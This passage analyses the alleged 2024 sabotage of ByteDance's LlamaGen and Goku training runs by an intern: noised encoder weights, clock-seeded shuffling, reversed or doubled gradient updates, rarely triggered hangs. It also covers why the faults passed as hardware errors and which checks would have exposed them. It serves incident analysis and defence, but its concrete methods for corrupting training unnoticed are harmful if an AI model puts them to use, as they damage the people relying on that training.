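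According to a somewhat different story that circulated in 2024, reported in TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, to insert destructive code. This is still unconfirmed. Nobody has publicly identified the flaw, and ByteDance did not mention one in the statements quoted in the press. Reports on the colleagues' statement mention Hugging Face only as the site where LlamaGen's author downloaded a clean encoder. The rumour may be a garbled description of the ordinary risk of loading model files, which does not require a flaw in Hugging Face.

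PyTorch's developers cited the ByteDance intern's attack in their notice as a recent example of the danger. This does not independently confirm that he used a checkpoint, since nothing suggests that they had seen ByteDance's systems. The attack also did not prompt their change, as they had been warning users since version 2.4, released in July 2024, months before the affair became public.

From version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default rebuilds only numerical data and a limited set of simple objects. The PyTorch team described the new default as an important security improvement that breaks compatibility with older programs. The versions available to the group in the spring of 2024 all had the old default. Pickle had lasted so long because it is a convenient way to save almost any object a researcher has made, including the settings and half-finished state of an experiment,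 in one step.

The new default is a considerable improvement, but users can turn it off, and someone whose old checkpoint won't load will be tempted to. PyTorch's developers intend people to do this only for files they trust, but people in a research group generally trust their colleagues' checkpoints.

The restricted mode also had a flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how a specially made checkpoint could corrupt a computer's memory even in that mode, and possibly run code. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 2.10 fixed it.

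File formats that hold only data avoid most of this risk. A file in safetensors, the best known of these formats, contains a table of contents and numbers, with no instructions to execute. Popular Hugging Face libraries already use it by default, according to Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*, a post on a programmer's blog. To resume a run, a team must also save things like the position in the data and the state of the random number generators, which takes some extra work in a format made for arrays of numbers.

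A data-only file format would not have protected LlamaGen's encoder, because weights with noise added are still numbers and the file loads normally. Detecting the damage requires comparing the file's fingerprint, such as a cryptographic hash, with that of the original.

### Barriers between teams and within a team

ByteDance says the harm did not reach its commercial business or its main models, and the former colleagues accuse Tian of damaging only his own group's projects. 凤凰网科技 writes that some infrastructure staff from outside the group were affected too. These were presumably the engineers who had come to help with Goku, and they would have lost time on it without anyone tampering with their own division's systems.

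Everything the colleagues describe happened inside one team. That could be because ByteDance had good barriers between its teams. It could equally be because Tian never tried to get past them, since every motive anyone has suggested concerns people and GPUs in his own group. Either way, barriers between teams could not have prevented the harm, because they don't restrict what people can do within their own team.

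Barriers between projects would have come closer to stopping him. Tian ran the VAR extension and had no obvious need to write to LlamaGen's files or change software on Goku's machines. But the group did not keep its projects separate. VAR and Goku drew on the same GPUs, members used each other's intermediate results, and Tian sat in the meetings where the team discussed Goku's faults. If Tian, the group's longest-serving intern, had asked for access to Goku's machines to help investigate, somebody might well have given it to him.

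Permissions alone can't solve the problem, because some people need access to do their work and a few of them will misuse it. ByteDance has had recent cases of misuse, though they concern leaks, not sabotage. In the second quarter of 2026, the company dismissed 114 employees for misconduct, according to 中新经纬's *字节通报二季度违规案例* (2026). Some had used their system permissions to look up confidential information and passed it on to other companies. Another had copied an internal code library against the rules.

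The remaining safeguard is to require a colleague's approval for changes to any library, encoder or dataset that others use, while leaving researchers complete freedom over their own experiments. 凤凰网科技 similarly concludes that a group sharing code and machines cannot rely on mutual trust to manage permissions and trace faults. A reviewer might still approve a change without reading it, or two people might conspire, though the colleagues accuse only Tian and he says he acted alone.

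### What the barriers cost

The main objection is that all this slows research down. Academic groups and small research teams get much of their speed from letting people open a colleague's directory, try something and fix whatever breaks. Every approval interrupts someone. If a library fault is spoiling a run on 1,000 GPUs, waiting an hour for permission to fix it wastes 1,000 GPU-hours.

Guo and colleagues write that users of large clusters may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow the system or impede research. They add that the tools companies use to protect office computers often work badly on a cluster, where scanning a petabyte of data for malware takes a very long time and can slow running jobs. They give no figures for any of these effects, and advise operators to measure the slowdown from each tool before deciding whether it is acceptable.

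Checking the software and ready-made models that a project depends on takes much less time than repeatedly checking its entire collection of videos. The encoder flan-t5-xxl, for example, has about 11 billion weights, which take up 44 gigabytes at four bytes each. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second could calculate the encoder's fingerprint in roughly 44 seconds, but it would need more than 11 days for a petabyte of data.

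The delay at the start of a job is also small. If verifying the image took two minutes, a run that restarted 28 times in 10 days would lose 56 minutes, or about 0.4 per cent of its time. Read-only images inconvenience researchers more than they waste GPU time, because every small change to a library means building a new image. That inconvenience is hard to measure and mostly affects people who are still experimenting.

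Operators now have more specific advice than they did in 2024. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 of NIST's general security measures to large computing clusters, including those that train AI models, and tried to limit the effect on performance. The earlier guidance had warned against applying one set of rules everywhere. A research group could follow that advice by protecting its long, expensive runs strictly and leaving small experiments alone.

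Such a policy would have put this group's Goku project behind the strict barriers and treated LlamaGen, which used fewer than 100 GPUs, as a small experiment. If the colleagues are right, the tampering started with LlamaGen. A small project probably doesn't need approvals and temporary rights for everything, but the extra 44 seconds would be manageable.

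## What the alleged changes did to the training runs

Tian admits only to stopping or freezing another intern's jobs. His former colleagues accuse him of stopping far more jobs, damaging a model that LlamaGen depended on, disordering the training data and corrupting the weight updates. They say he disguised all of this as random faults. Some of these changes would only have delayed the team, while others would have left lasting damage in the saved checkpoints.

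### Stopped and frozen jobs

The colleagues say that individual processes in Goku's jobs sometimes died and sometimes kept running but skipped an exchange of gradients. In either case the other processes cannot finish the step, and the whole job usually crashes or hangs.

DoNews quotes Tian as saying that his GPT-written program made the other intern's jobs "stop or get stuck". A stopped job releases its GPUs, but a stuck one normally keeps them idle until a time limit expires or somebody notices. Freezing a job would therefore have freed the intern's excess GPUs, Tian's stated aim, only after a delay.

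According to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇*, one of the files the colleagues list, kill.py, ended selected jobs. Of the items on their list, it comes closest to what Tian admits. If it is the program he had GPT write, both sides agree that it existed but disagree about how often he used it and against whom.

Goku's team saw its runs break off, at first every day or two, the colleagues say, and later after barely two or three hours. If the team saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a hung job took 30 minutes to time out, each interruption would waste about 45 minutes on every GPU: the half-hour wait, plus an average of 15 minutes' work since the last save. Both settings are typical, though nobody has published Goku's. At one interruption every day and a half, the team would lose about 2 per cent of its GPU time, rising to 30 per cent at one every two and a half hours, before counting the time needed to restart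 the job.

The last checkpoint before a stop is still sound, however, so the next run can continue from it. The actions Tian admits to could therefore waste a great deal of time but could not make a model worse.

### The damaged text encoder

LlamaGen could learn to draw from captions only if the text encoder converted them into numbers that preserved their meaning, so that "a red car" and "a blue bird" had clearly different numbers. LlamaGen's team computed these numbers in advance, according to *双面田柯宇*. Training therefore adjusted only the image generator and could not repair a faulty encoder.

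If the damage to an encoder stays the same, the encoder still converts a given caption into the same numbers every time. The generator could learn to use those numbers if they kept enough of the caption's meaning. According to the colleagues, LlamaGen did not train properly until its first author replaced the encoder, which implies that the numbers kept too little of the meaning.

*双面田柯宇* gives a more dramatic account, in which the images decayed into patches of colour and noise. It puts LlamaGen's FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, above 80. Lower is better, and VAR scored 1.73 on a standard test of generating images by category. The first author reportedly spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and checking the storage for lost data.

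A damaged encoder doesn't fully explain such images. A generator that learns nothing from its captions should still learn what pictures look like in general and produce passable pictures that don't match the prompts. Either something else was also wrong or the article exaggerates. The other reports say only that training kept failing, which is easier to believe.

Every checkpoint from those weeks came from a generator that had been trained to match images to the wrong numbers, so the harm lasted after the runs stopped. Switching to a clean encoder would not have fixed the generator, because it had not been trained on that encoder's output. The team would have had to repeat at least the part of the training that used captions. LlamaGen's other models, which generate images by category, don't need a text encoder and should have been unaffected.

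### Separately shuffled data

The altered code that the team found on 30 July affected how workers divide the training examples. According to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*, the random seed for shuffling "should be identical across all processes". 字母榜 explains that with the altered code, the workers no longer had the examples in the same order.

In a small hypothetical run, eight workers share 8,000 examples, and each takes 1,000 per pass. If they all shuffle the list identically, their shares don't overlap and the run uses every example exactly once. If each worker shuffles separately, it takes a random eighth of the list, regardless of what the others take. Each worker then misses a given example with probability 7/8, and all eight miss it with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34 per cent. About 2,750 examples go unused in that pass, while about 2,100 are used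 twice or more.

With R workers the general formula is

share of examples that nobody sees in one pass = (1 − 1/R)^R

The share of unused examples rises slowly with the number of workers and levels off at about 37 per cent. It shrinks if the run makes several passes, because the workers draw new subsets each time. With many workers, about 14 per cent of the examples are still unused after two passes, and about 5 per cent after three.

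*双面田柯宇* says that the run repeated some data dozens of times, which cannot be right for a single pass. Each worker uses an example at most once per pass, so eight workers can use it at most eight times. Even with thousands of workers and a collection as large as Goku's 36 million clips, only about four clips would be used ten times or more. Over dozens of passes, an example would be used dozens of times even if the shuffling worked correctly.

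The run continues because no training step depends on which examples the other workers have. Each worker gets the right number of valid examples, computes an ordinary gradient and exchanges it with the others on time. The average gradient is still a fair estimate, since each worker has a random sample of the collection, but the model learns from less varied data than it should. Large video models can be an exception because they sometimes split one long clip among several workers. Those workers must all load the same clip, and shuffling separately could combine parts of different videos.

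Apart from that case, disordered data would have done Goku's models little harm. It would not normally cause loss spikes either. So the tampering best supported by evidence, a changed file on a Goku machine, probably doesn't explain the failures the team complained about most. The colleagues attribute those failures to the other changes.

The team did lose the ability to repeat a run. According to the colleagues, the altered code put the training examples in a new order every time a job started. An engineer who went back to the checkpoint before a loss spike would therefore have fed the model different examples, and the spike might not have come back. Goku's checkpoints stored the state of the random procedures so that a run could resume exactly, but this doesn't help if the shuffling takes its seed from somewhere else. A resumed run normally skips the examples it has already used, but after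 a fresh shuffle it skips an arbitrary set, so frequent restarts would have added to the disorder.

Runs also became harder to compare. To test whether a new setting helps, researchers train two models that differ only in that setting and give both the same data in the same order. If the order differs too, a small improvement may be due to chance. *双面田柯宇* reports that Goku's comparisons nearly stopped, although the constant interruptions would have been enough to cause that.

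Checkpoints from these runs would mostly have been usable. Once the shuffling worked again, further passes would have filled the gaps.

### Updates that were too large or went the wrong way

The most damaging allegations concern how the optimizer updates the weights. The colleagues say one altered file made the optimizer add the gradient instead of subtracting it, and another doubled the gradient at the point where the program should limit the gradient's length.

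Adding the gradient moves the model towards a larger error. One such step does little harm, since it undoes roughly one good step. If all workers did it all the time, the loss would climb immediately and anyone watching would notice. But according to *双面田柯宇*, the reversal affected only some workers, which violates the requirement that all copies of the model stay identical.

Suppose a weight is 2.00 and the correct update subtracts 0.01. Most workers then have 1.99, but a worker that adds 0.01 instead has 2.01. Even if every later update is correct, the gap of 0.02 remains, because the workers exchange gradients but never compare weights. They then compute gradients for slightly different models, so the average isn't exactly right for any of them. Repeated errors push the models further apart.

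Goku's setup made this worse in one respect, because its team split the weights among the workers in a group. A reversed update would have damaged the group's only copy of one part, which the other workers would then have fetched and used.

The effect of the doubled gradient is harder to judge. According to an opinion essay on 虎嗅网, it doubled the size of every training step. That would be true with plain gradient descent, but AdamW divides each step by the gradient's usual size, so a consistent doubling cancels out. If Goku used AdamW, as VAR and LlamaGen did, the doubling alone would have had little effect.

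Losing the limit on gradient length would have mattered more. If the altered function still shortened long gradients before doubling them, the limit only rose, for example from 1.0 to 2.0. If it no longer shortened them, an unusual batch could send the optimizer a gradient 50 times the normal length. With the settings that VAR and LlamaGen used, that batch would outweigh each new gradient in the running average for more than 35 steps. 虎嗅网 reports that the altered clipping code enlarged the gradient every time, which suggests that it no longer limited anything, but the wording is ambiguous.

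According to 快科技, Goku's team saw sudden jumps in the loss, runs that quit for no clear reason, and the same code working one time and failing the next. The colleagues say that as the spikes became frequent, they could no longer run any meaningful experiment. Faulty updates would produce these symptoms, but so would some ordinary faults, and none of the reports reproduces a training log that links a specific spike to an altered file. The colleagues made the connection afterwards by comparing the files with the failures they remembered and had recorded.

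Unlike a stopped job, a bad update damages the model's weights, and the next checkpoint saves them along with the optimizer's distorted averages. Moving the job to a clean machine doesn't help if it resumes from that checkpoint. *双面田柯宇* reports that the team repeatedly had to discard checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce. It also describes a change that let runs continue after their arithmetic had failed, so that GPUs spent days training a model that could not be recovered.

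Some affected checkpoints would still have been useful. Training can recover from a moderate disturbance, because correct gradients lead towards a smaller error from wherever the weights happen to be. But the team didn't know that anyone had tampered with the updates, let alone when the tampering started, so it couldn't tell which checkpoints were safe to resume from.

### What kind of attack this was

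All the alleged changes would have delayed models or made them worse. No account accuses Tian of planting a hidden behaviour in a model that ByteDance released.

Planting a behaviour is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker teaches a model to respond in a chosen way to a chosen signal, for example to ignore a certain person in pictures. The model has to work well otherwise, or nobody will use it, so the attacker usually selects or alters particular training examples. The changes that the colleagues describe were indiscriminate. Noise in the encoder affects captions on every subject, separate shuffling leaves out examples at random, and a reversed update makes the model worse at whatever it was just learning. The team would have seen the poor results and thrown the model away.

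In the colleagues' statement, "backdoor" means a hidden way to log in to machines and run commands, rather than a hidden behaviour of this kind, which is what the word often means in machine learning. 字母榜 likewise describes a login backdoor carried by a checkpoint. Someone might have used that access to plant a hidden behaviour later, but nobody alleges that anyone did.

The demo that allegedly ran PixArt is closer to a hidden behaviour, since it secretly added "City" to every request. But the program around the model, not the model, added the word, and the demo was for testing inside the group. If the colleagues are right, the demo misled them about Tian's progress but didn't damage anyone's training.

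According to TechNode, the message that spread through WeChat groups in October 2024 accused the intern of inserting code to make training results less reliable. The intern's colleagues do not claim that the versions of LlamaGen and Goku they later published are still damaged.

Tian's objection to the word "poisoning" is therefore reasonable if he did only what he admits, because stopping a job doesn't change the model. But secretly damaging an encoder that others train with could count as poisoning, since researchers also use the word for attacks that only make a model worse.

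## Why the failures passed for ordinary faults for months

Accounts differ on how much time passed between the first tampering and its discovery. Tian's account implies roughly ten days, if he stopped because the tampering was discovered. ByteDance's disciplinary notice implies up to two months, and the former colleagues' account implies about four and a half months.

A ten-day delay in noticing a training fault is not unusual. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers who trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, took ten days to notice an accidental fault and four more to diagnose and fix it. A delay of two months or more is harder to explain, especially since the Goku team spent much of that time looking for the cause. But there may have been little to notice in the first weeks, because large training runs break down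 all the time.

### How often a run of this size breaks anyway

Meta's training of its language model Llama 3 provides a baseline. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to the figures from Meta's paper that 虎嗅网 quotes. The average amount of computing between two interruptions was therefore

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours

If the risk grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 800 GPUs would break about every 2.6 days. Nobody has published the size of Goku's runs in the summer of 2024, so the 800 is an assumption. *双面田柯宇* describes a cluster of about a hundred machines, which fits that figure because such machines usually hold eight GPUs each.

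Goku's runs at first broke off every day or two, according to the colleagues, which means between 3.5 and 7 times a week. The baseline predicts 2.65 times a week. If failures happen independently of one another, the probability of five or more in one week is

1 − e^(−2.65) × (1 + 2.65 + 2.65²/2 + 2.65³/6 + 2.65⁴/24) ≈ 0.13

A healthy run would therefore have a week that bad about once every eight weeks. Seven failures in a week would be much more suspicious, because that would happen in only about 2 per cent of a healthy run's weeks. But *双面田柯宇* gives Goku's early rate as one failure every two to three days, which matches the baseline.

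A longer count would have been more informative. Five failures a week for four weeks makes 20, against an expected 10.6, and chance alone would produce that many less than 1 per cent of the time. Somebody who kept count through May could have concluded that Goku broke down more often than Llama 3, but not that anything unusual was going on, because new software fails more often and Goku was a month old.

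This is the main weakness of the comparison with Meta, and ByteDance's own figures give some idea of how much it matters. Wan and colleagues followed two language-model runs on 9,600 GPUs each. One used an established design for three months and had 175 recorded incidents, or one per 118,000 GPU-hours. The other used a newer design, with many custom optimisations, for one month and had 125, or one per 55,000. Even excluding restarts that engineers chose to make, the newer design had nearly twice as many incidents per GPU-hour. Both runs also used a recovery system that ByteDance had built for the purpose. If Goku's new code doubled Meta's rate, the expected interval on 800 GPUs would fall to 1.3 days, and the early failures would look normal.

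The ByteDance job that ran in 28 stretches over 10 days makes the failures look even more ordinary. It restarted about every nine hours on 1,000 GPUs, equivalent to every 11 hours on 800. Many of those restarts were deliberate, so this isn't a pure failure rate, but people at the company would have been used to seeing restarts that often.

The calculation is uncertain in other ways. A run on 400 GPUs would break every five days at Meta's rate, and one on 2,000 about once a day. Failures also cluster, because a bad machine may crash a job several times before anyone removes it, so weeks with many failures are more common than the formula suggests. Wan et al. quote a slightly higher rate for Llama 3, one interruption every 2.78 hours instead of every 3.1, which would change the 2.6 days to 2.4. The colleagues' rates for Goku are round numbers from a statement made two years later.

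None of this explains the later failures. By their account, runs eventually could not last two or three hours. That failure rate is 20 to 30 times the baseline and about four or five times the rate of the ByteDance job with 28 stretches, even counting that job's deliberate restarts. A run that fails this often has something specific wrong with it, but an ordinary bug that strikes every few thousand steps would have the same effect, and in a project a few months old a bug was by far the likelier guess. The base rates explain the lack of alarm in the spring. By the summer everyone was alarmed but struggled to find the cause.

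LlamaGen was a small project that used fewer than 100 GPUs in March, so at Meta's rate it would have crashed no more than once in three weeks. A saboteur who stopped its jobs every other day would have attracted attention quickly. The alleged damage to its text encoder caused no crashes, so the frequency of ordinary crashes cannot explain why it was not noticed quickly.

### Errors without an error message

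When a training job crashes, the program usually leaves a message, which often points to a machine. Wan and colleagues report that such failures take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace. These failures make up most of the roughly 55,000 incidents that ByteDance recorded in three months across 778,135 training jobs. The most common, at 36 per cent, were errors in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs.

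Hung jobs made up another 10 per cent and took much longer to trace. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one hang manually. In another case, it took them several days of background tests to find defective cores in two machines. Only 148 incidents, 0.3 per cent of the total, involved a loss that had turned into NaN. These counts leave out the worst cases, which went unnoticed and so were never recorded.

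Engineers could tell little about a failure's cause from its symptoms. Wan and colleagues traced 92 hangs, memory errors and NaN values from one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. They attributed 45 to the infrastructure and 47 to users' code, and their classification had no category for sabotage. Hangs came mostly from the infrastructure and memory errors mostly from code, but each symptom had both kinds of cause. An engineer who saw a Goku job hang therefore had good reason to suspect the network or the machines first, and then the team's own code.

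A silent error doesn't even produce a symptom to start from. Teams mostly judge a run by its loss and the size of its gradients, and both can look fine while the training is wrong. BLOOM's loss curve looked healthy while copies of the weights on different GPUs drifted apart, which made checkpoints invalid. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on finding such bugs, includes an example in which a faulty program's loss and gradient curves stay close to those of a correct one for many steps. The drift in BLOOM, which did not come from an attack, resembles what the alleged reversed updates would have done to Goku.

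Loss spikes also happen without sabotage. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues count 17 loss explosions in the training of OPT-175B, an earlier language model from Meta.

A hardware fault also fitted Goku's symptoms closely. A defective GPU sometimes returns a wrong result without reporting any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed 6 of the interruptions in Llama 3's training to it, and that Google estimated it struck every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

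Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because of such errors. Some had been healthy when they entered service. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so two healthy machines would produce identical results and any difference had to come from the hardware. Three of the 15 made no errors in the first experiment, and others made them in bursts separated by long periods without errors. Over longer training, the loss stayed similar to the healthy machine's while the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, some machines produced loss spikes, a few of which ruined the model.

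Compare this with the Goku team's trouble, in which the same code reportedly worked one time and failed the next. In *双面田柯宇*, 99 machines ran smoothly while the numbers on one exploded, and when engineers took that machine out and tested it alone, it behaved normally. Anyone familiar with silent data corruption would have recognised the pattern. The standard tests could not rule it out either. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of such defects. Suppose an engineer thinks it an even bet that a machine is defective, and the machine passes. The probability of a defect only falls to

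0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23 per cent

The size of the errors might have distinguished sabotage from hardware faults. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, hardware errors changed the gradient by at most 5 per cent of its length, and by less than 2 per cent on 12 of the 15 machines. Doubling a gradient changes it by 100 per cent and reversing it changes it by 200 per cent, so errors of that size are a poor match for a slightly defective chip. But to measure the error, the team would have had to repeat the same training step on a clean machine, including the clipping and the update, and the study with the comparison figures did not appear until 2025.

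Some of the alleged changes were also designed to take effect rarely. 虎嗅网 describes four files in Tian's directory named 18, 19, 20 and 21, after the probabilities that a worker would skip an exchange with the others, which ranged from 1/2¹⁸ (one in 262,000) to 1/2²¹ (one in 2.1 million). If 800 workers each made one exchange per step, a job would hang about every 330 steps at the most frequent setting and about every 2,600 at the rarest. The true interval depends on how many exchanges each step needed and how many machines had the altered code, and no one has published either figure. Switching from the rarest setting to the most frequent would make hangs eight times as common, enough to turn one failure a day into one every three hours, though no one has reported that the files were used in that order.

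The fault triggered rarely, which helps explain why suspect machines passed their tests. An hour-long test in which eight workers on one machine made an exchange every second would catch it about one time in ten at the most frequent setting, and about one time in 70 at the rarest. Engineers who ran NVIDIA's communication tests would not have seen it at all, because those tests don't use PyTorch.

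### The missed clue in LlamaGen

If the colleagues are right about when the tampering began, the best chance to catch it early came in the spring. According to 字母榜, LlamaGen's first author got training to work with a fresh copy of the text encoder, but nobody found out what had been wrong with the old one.

Comparing the two files would have taken a few minutes and made a storage fault look unlikely. A disk fault or an interrupted transfer normally damages particular stretches of a file and leaves the rest intact, but the alleged tampering changed weights throughout the file, which storage systems don't do by accident. Someone might still have thought a colleague had saved an experiment over the shared copy by mistake, but the next step would have been to ask who had written to the file, and perhaps to search the code archive, where the colleagues later found the record from March.

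*双面田柯宇* suggests why the question did not come up. The first author initially believed that the shared storage was losing data. When he replaced the encoder, he also stopped reading it from the shared storage, so the improvement that followed seemed to confirm his mistaken theory.

He also had little reason to keep investigating, since the fault had cleared and he was running a small research project with a paper to write. Teams with far more resources also move on once a fault clears. Wan and colleagues found that restarting resolved 23 per cent of failures in 19 of ByteDance's largest training jobs. Their system attributes those failures to passing faults such as a dropped connection. They recommend prioritising quick isolation of a suspect machine over finding the exact cause, because thousands of GPUs stand idle during an investigation. That is sensible when faults are accidental, since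 a passing fault does no further harm once it clears. But if somebody is causing the faults, moving on without an explanation gives that person more time to cause others.

It is easy to judge the first author too harshly, because the clue looks important only to someone who knows what the team found in July, and many problems in research code disappear when someone reinstalls something. Still, the first author had reason to find out how a shared file had gone bad, since other people could have been using it.

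### The search from May to July

Goku's team searched hard for a cause. During the worst month or two, engineers watched the runs in shifts around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over the investigation, at 9:30 Beijing time according to *双面田柯宇*. They went through logs, reran jobs and tried to reproduce the failures on other machines, according to 凤凰网科技. They suspected the network switches, which might have been losing small amounts of data, and the numerical precision of PyTorch's operations, among other possible causes. 虎嗅网 reports that the repeated failures made many of the engineers doubt their own technical judgment.

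One successful run is weak evidence that an intermittent fault has been fixed. Suppose runs break every day and a half on average, and an engineer makes a change that fixes nothing. The next run still has an even chance of lasting a day. It would have to last four and a half days before the probability of its doing so by luck fell to 5 per cent. Testing ten possible causes to that standard, one after another, takes a month and a half. A team under pressure to train a video model will not wait that long, so it makes several changes together, or declares the problem solved after one good day and sees it return the next.

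The search went on for weeks, although by this reasoning it should have become easier as the failures became more frequent. At one failure every two and a half hours, seven and a half hours are enough to judge a fix, and a team working around the clock can test three a day. One likely reason the search took so long is that most of the fixes changed the project's own code, its settings or the hardware, but not the installed copy of PyTorch. Engineers checking what a PyTorch function does normally read the official source, which was correct. The colleagues also say that Tian took part in the search and adapted his code to what he learned there. This would have made test results depend on his changes as well as on the fix being tested.

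The shift system put many people on the problem, but each saw only eight hours of it at a time, so the team depended on handover meetings to spot patterns across shifts. It is not publicly known whether anyone kept a single table of failures by machine, time and software version. With such a table, the team could have checked whether Goku failed more often than other projects on the same pool of GPUs. Defective hardware would have affected VAR's jobs too, whereas failures confined to Goku would have suggested that its software was faulty or that someone was interfering with it.

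### Which checks would have shortened the lag

Engineers have published a lot about training failures like these since 2024, much of it from ByteDance. Almost all of this work assumes the failures are accidental. Some of the methods would also have worked against tampering, but a few might have made tampering harder to find.

The most promising check is one that Wan and colleagues mention in passing. When ByteDance's engineers restart a language-model run after changing its code, they may go back several steps, repeat them, and check that the loss matches the earlier values to the last bit. The altered shuffling code took its seed from the clock, in billionths of a second, so repeated steps would have used different examples and produced different losses. The check would have failed at the first restart after the change, but it only works if the program otherwise gives identical results every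 time, and Goku's may not have done so. A cruder check doesn't need identical results. Engineers could start the same job twice with the same seed and print the first hundred examples that each worker reads. If the lists differed, the shuffling would be broken, and they would have only a few files to search. Nobody has said when the shuffling code first changed, so it's impossible to calculate how many weeks either check would have saved.

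TrainCheck, from the University of Michigan, automates a broader kind of check. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues designed it to infer rules that hold throughout correct training and check a run against them as it proceeds. One rule might be that all copies of a weight are equal after every update. In a test on 20 silent errors from real projects, TrainCheck caught 18 within one step, while existing methods caught 2, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). It also found six unknown bugs in widely used training libraries. A rule about equal copies would have exposed a reversed update on some workers as soon as it happened, instead of weeks later.

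However, those 20 errors were accidental, so nobody had designed them to escape a checker. TrainCheck works inside the training process, so, like a fingerprint check, it would need protection from anyone able to replace PyTorch's files. Such a person could make it report no errors, much as the altered clipping function allegedly reported normal gradient lengths. It could also learn the wrong rules from a machine that was already compromised. Even so, the sabotage would have taken considerably more work with TrainCheck in place. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, note that teams still mostly rely on coarse, noisy signals, so the Goku team's methods in 2024 were not unusually poor.

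*TTrace* instead compares the values inside a distributed program with those of a trusted reference program. Two correct programs never produce exactly the same values, because computers round their results, so the method calculates how large a difference rounding can explain. This would work very well for detecting a doubled or reversed gradient, provided that the reference ran on a clean installation. If both programs loaded the same altered PyTorch, their values would match but be wrong. The method is also meant for use before training starts, so it would miss a file that changed afterwards or a fault that occurs once in 262,000 exchanges.

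Checks for defective hardware would have been less useful. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes SDCHunter, a system that has handled 40 cases of silent data corruption at ByteDance. GPUs that pass general tests often fail only on particular data, so SDCHunter replays the exact job and data that caused the trouble. Nobody can replay the exact data if the shuffling depends on the clock. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect such corruption while training continues, drawing on 35 million GPU-hours of experience. When a search like this identifies a suspect machine, engineers remove it, the job recovers, and everyone concludes that the hardware was bad. If they then reinstall the machine's software, they erase the evidence.

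Automatic repair has a similar drawback. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious updates and recomputes the last step when it finds one. This worked on language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than Goku's. Recomputing helps with an intermittent fault, but a library that doubles every gradient will double the recomputed one too. Alarms for large deviations may also miss serious errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the errors that look biggest at first are not always the most harmful, because some fade while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. ByteDance's monitoring, as Wan and colleagues describe it, treats a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradient as a fault signal. A doubling would have stayed well below that threshold, even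 if the log had recorded it accurately.

Wan and colleagues do allow for human error. If a job keeps failing, their system goes back to an earlier version of the users' code, which solved 9 per cent of failures in their largest jobs. To save time, it doesn't replace the rest of the software, so an altered PyTorch would have stayed in place. But if the earlier code used to run well and now crashes too, the cause must be something else, such as the machines, the data or the installed libraries.

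The Goku team could have tested this in 2024 with no new tools by running the same job on the same machines, once with the existing containers and once with fresh ones from a trusted source. At the later failure rate, a run with fresh containers would have needed less than eight hours to show a difference. The team could then have compared the old and new files, as LlamaGen's author could have compared his two encoders. If the failures had stopped and then returned a few days later, a second comparison would have shown whether someone had changed the new containers too. A fingerprint check at every start would have been quicker still, because it requires no theory about what is wrong. It would have cut the delay in finding the altered PyTorch files to about the time between two restarts, but it would not have caught someone stopping jobs, which is all that Tian admits to.

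## How the tampering was found and tied to one person

The Goku team found the altered PyTorch code without being alerted by an alarm. 凤凰网科技 calls the discovery accidental, because someone investigating a fault happened to open the right file. According to an opinion essay on 虎嗅网, ByteDance's security staff watched for outside intruders and leaks, but their monitoring did not cover an employee quietly spoiling a colleague's experiment. Tian has said that he quickly lost access to ByteDance's systems after the company found him out, but he has not said how it found him out. The account below comes from the colleagues' statement, mainly as 字母榜 retells it.

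### 30 and 31 July 2024

Engineers had been restarting troublesome machines, which then worked again, according to the essay on 虎嗅网. On the morning of 30 July, a team member looked through the software in one such machine's Docker container. The line that set the random seed in PyTorch's code for dividing up the training examples now read the time from the computer's clock. A hardware fault would not replace one working line of code with another, so somebody must have changed it.

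The team reported the discovery the same day and checked who had logged in to the machine. The records showed only its owner and Tian. The group's leader asked Tian what he had been doing there, and he said he had just wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence and did not pursue the matter further that day.

On 31 July another member found a large number of suspicious files in Tian's personal directory, including kill.py, nonan, raw_adamw.py and clip_grad.py. Everyone working on the faults stopped their other work and compared the code with the failures of the previous months. The security department then took over and questioned Tian, which 虎嗅网 says happened in August. The colleagues emphasize how calm he was, though an innocent person might also have been calm.

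In *双面田柯宇*, investigators catch Tian on the spot, and security and engineering staff secure his files the next day. The other reports describe a question from his boss and a chance find by a colleague. The difference affects the quality of the evidence, because security staff would normally copy such files before anyone worked on them, so that they could later show that nobody had changed them. By most accounts, people who had lost months of work to the failures found the files and spent a day on them first. A court or an outside expert would want to know when someone made the first protected copy, though the delay is not a sign of forgery.

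### What the login record proves

The installation script that the colleagues describe is much harder to explain innocently than the altered line, because someone running an honest test has no reason to restore a file's old modification date. An engineer hunting for the fault might have changed the line to see whether the crashes depended on the data order, then forgotten to change it back.

If each account belonged to only one person, the login record narrows the suspects to two people, one of whom had little reason to wreck training on his own machine. If several interns shared an account, the record doesn't show which of them used it.

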